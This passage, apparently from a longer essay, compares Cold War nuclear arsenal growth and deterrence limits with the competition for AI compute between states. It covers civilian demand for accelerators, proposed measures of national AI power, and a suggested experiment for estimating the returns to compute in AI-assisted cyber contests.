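The United States cut its total of nuclear warheads to about 24,000 by 1980, even though the Soviet total more than tripled over the same years. A simple model of two equal states responding to each other's purchases does not predict this. One explanation is that each side had enough warheads to deter the other. In the late 1960s, analysts working for the US defence secretary Robert McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would destroy 76% of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77%, so by that measure doubling the number added almost nothing.

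The United States remained interested in nuclear strength even as it cut its arsenal. More accurate missiles could do the same job with fewer warheads, and the armed forces retired many short-range and air-defence weapons that they no longer wanted. The United States also kept buying faster computers to maintain the remaining weapons.

Treaties explain more of the later decline. The agreements of the 1970s limited some missiles and launchers but did not require smaller total stockpiles. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles, and another in 1991 made deep cuts to long-range forces. Those treaties came as the Cold War was ending, so fear of the other side was also fading, which corresponds to a lower V in the contest formula. Cost mattered as well, particularly to the Soviet Union in its last years, because warheads need guards, maintenance and something to carry them.

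Rivals can stop building up their arsenals, but the United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to do so. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads for nearly two decades after McNamara's analysts found that more would achieve little, and the United States and Russia each still have several times the 400 in the analysts' calculation. The decline in their arsenals may not be permanent. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and outside estimates of China's stockpile roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600.

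### Is there such a thing as enough compute?

Deterrence has a limit because it depends on how much damage a state can do, and a city can only be destroyed once. Some military uses of compute, such as translation and radar processing, have similar limits. Even in cyber operations, the two sides may eventually run out of software flaws to find.

Other uses have no obvious limit. A system that plans against an intelligent opponent can always benefit from looking further ahead, and it has to keep improving as its opponent does. New uses also keep appearing. A ministry that had all the compute it wanted for satellite images in 2022 would have run short once it started using AI agents. It is therefore easier to determine how much compute is enough for one task than for a whole armed force.

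Civilian uses make a general halt even less likely. A warhead has no commercial value, so a state that decides it has too many can save money by dismantling some. Accelerators earn revenue, so cloud companies would keep buying them even if every defence ministry stopped, and each state would still worry about how quickly its rival could turn commercial data centres to military work. A treaty that capped compute would also restrict ordinary businesses, and inspectors who counted the chips would still not know how the chips were being used.

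Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that the effort people put into working against each other costs economies considerably more than the inefficiencies economists usually measure. Compute's civilian value makes an overlarge purchase less wasteful, because spare accelerators can go to universities or companies unless they are locked inside a classified building. But accelerators lose value within a few years as better chips arrive, so a state that wants only to keep its relative position has to keep buying them, whereas a warhead can stay in service for decades.

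A large civilian stock of compute could even reduce military purchases, because a government that trusts its cloud companies can rent their capacity in an emergency and own less in peacetime. That would lower the defence ministry's bill but not the country's total compute, so figures for defence spending alone would understate the rivalry.

### Counting AI as national power

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to measure a state's strength in AI. One of them, *AI Sovereignty*, uses a state's total computing speed and the number of leading models it has, both in the newest generation and in earlier ones. It compares AI models to fighter aircraft, because a small fleet of modern jets can beat a larger fleet of old ones. It also measures the shares of that compute and of those models that the state itself controls.

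The paper's supplement includes real hardware values of 4 petaflops per H100 accelerator and 32 accelerators per cabinet. At that rate, one zettaflop (a thousand exaflops) would take 250,000 accelerators in about 7,800 cabinets. Epoch AI's estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide would come to at least 60 zettaflops. These are maximum speeds for low-precision arithmetic, so they cannot be compared with El Capitan's.

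Chip speeds, electricity use and the number of published models can be measured or counted, but the paper acknowledges that their link to national power is an assumption. It describes its measures as notional and leaves the simulation of rival states to later work. Its curves show AI capability growing quickly and then levelling off as electricity, water and skilled workers run short, but these curves are hypotheses that nobody has yet fitted to data.

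Pruet and colleagues suggest two other measures but give no values for them. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be how long the country's compute takes to be ready after the government decides to use it for a national purpose. The second measure would be particularly useful for comparing a state that owns its machines with one that depends on commercial data centres, and a government could estimate it by running a drill.

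Experiments could also give a first estimate of r. Two teams could use the same AI model to attack and defend identical networks, swapping roles between rounds, with one team allowed ten times as many tokens. If the team with more tokens won 60 rounds out of 100, r would be about 0.18. If it won 91, r would be about 1. AISI's simulated networks could host such trials once they have active defenders.
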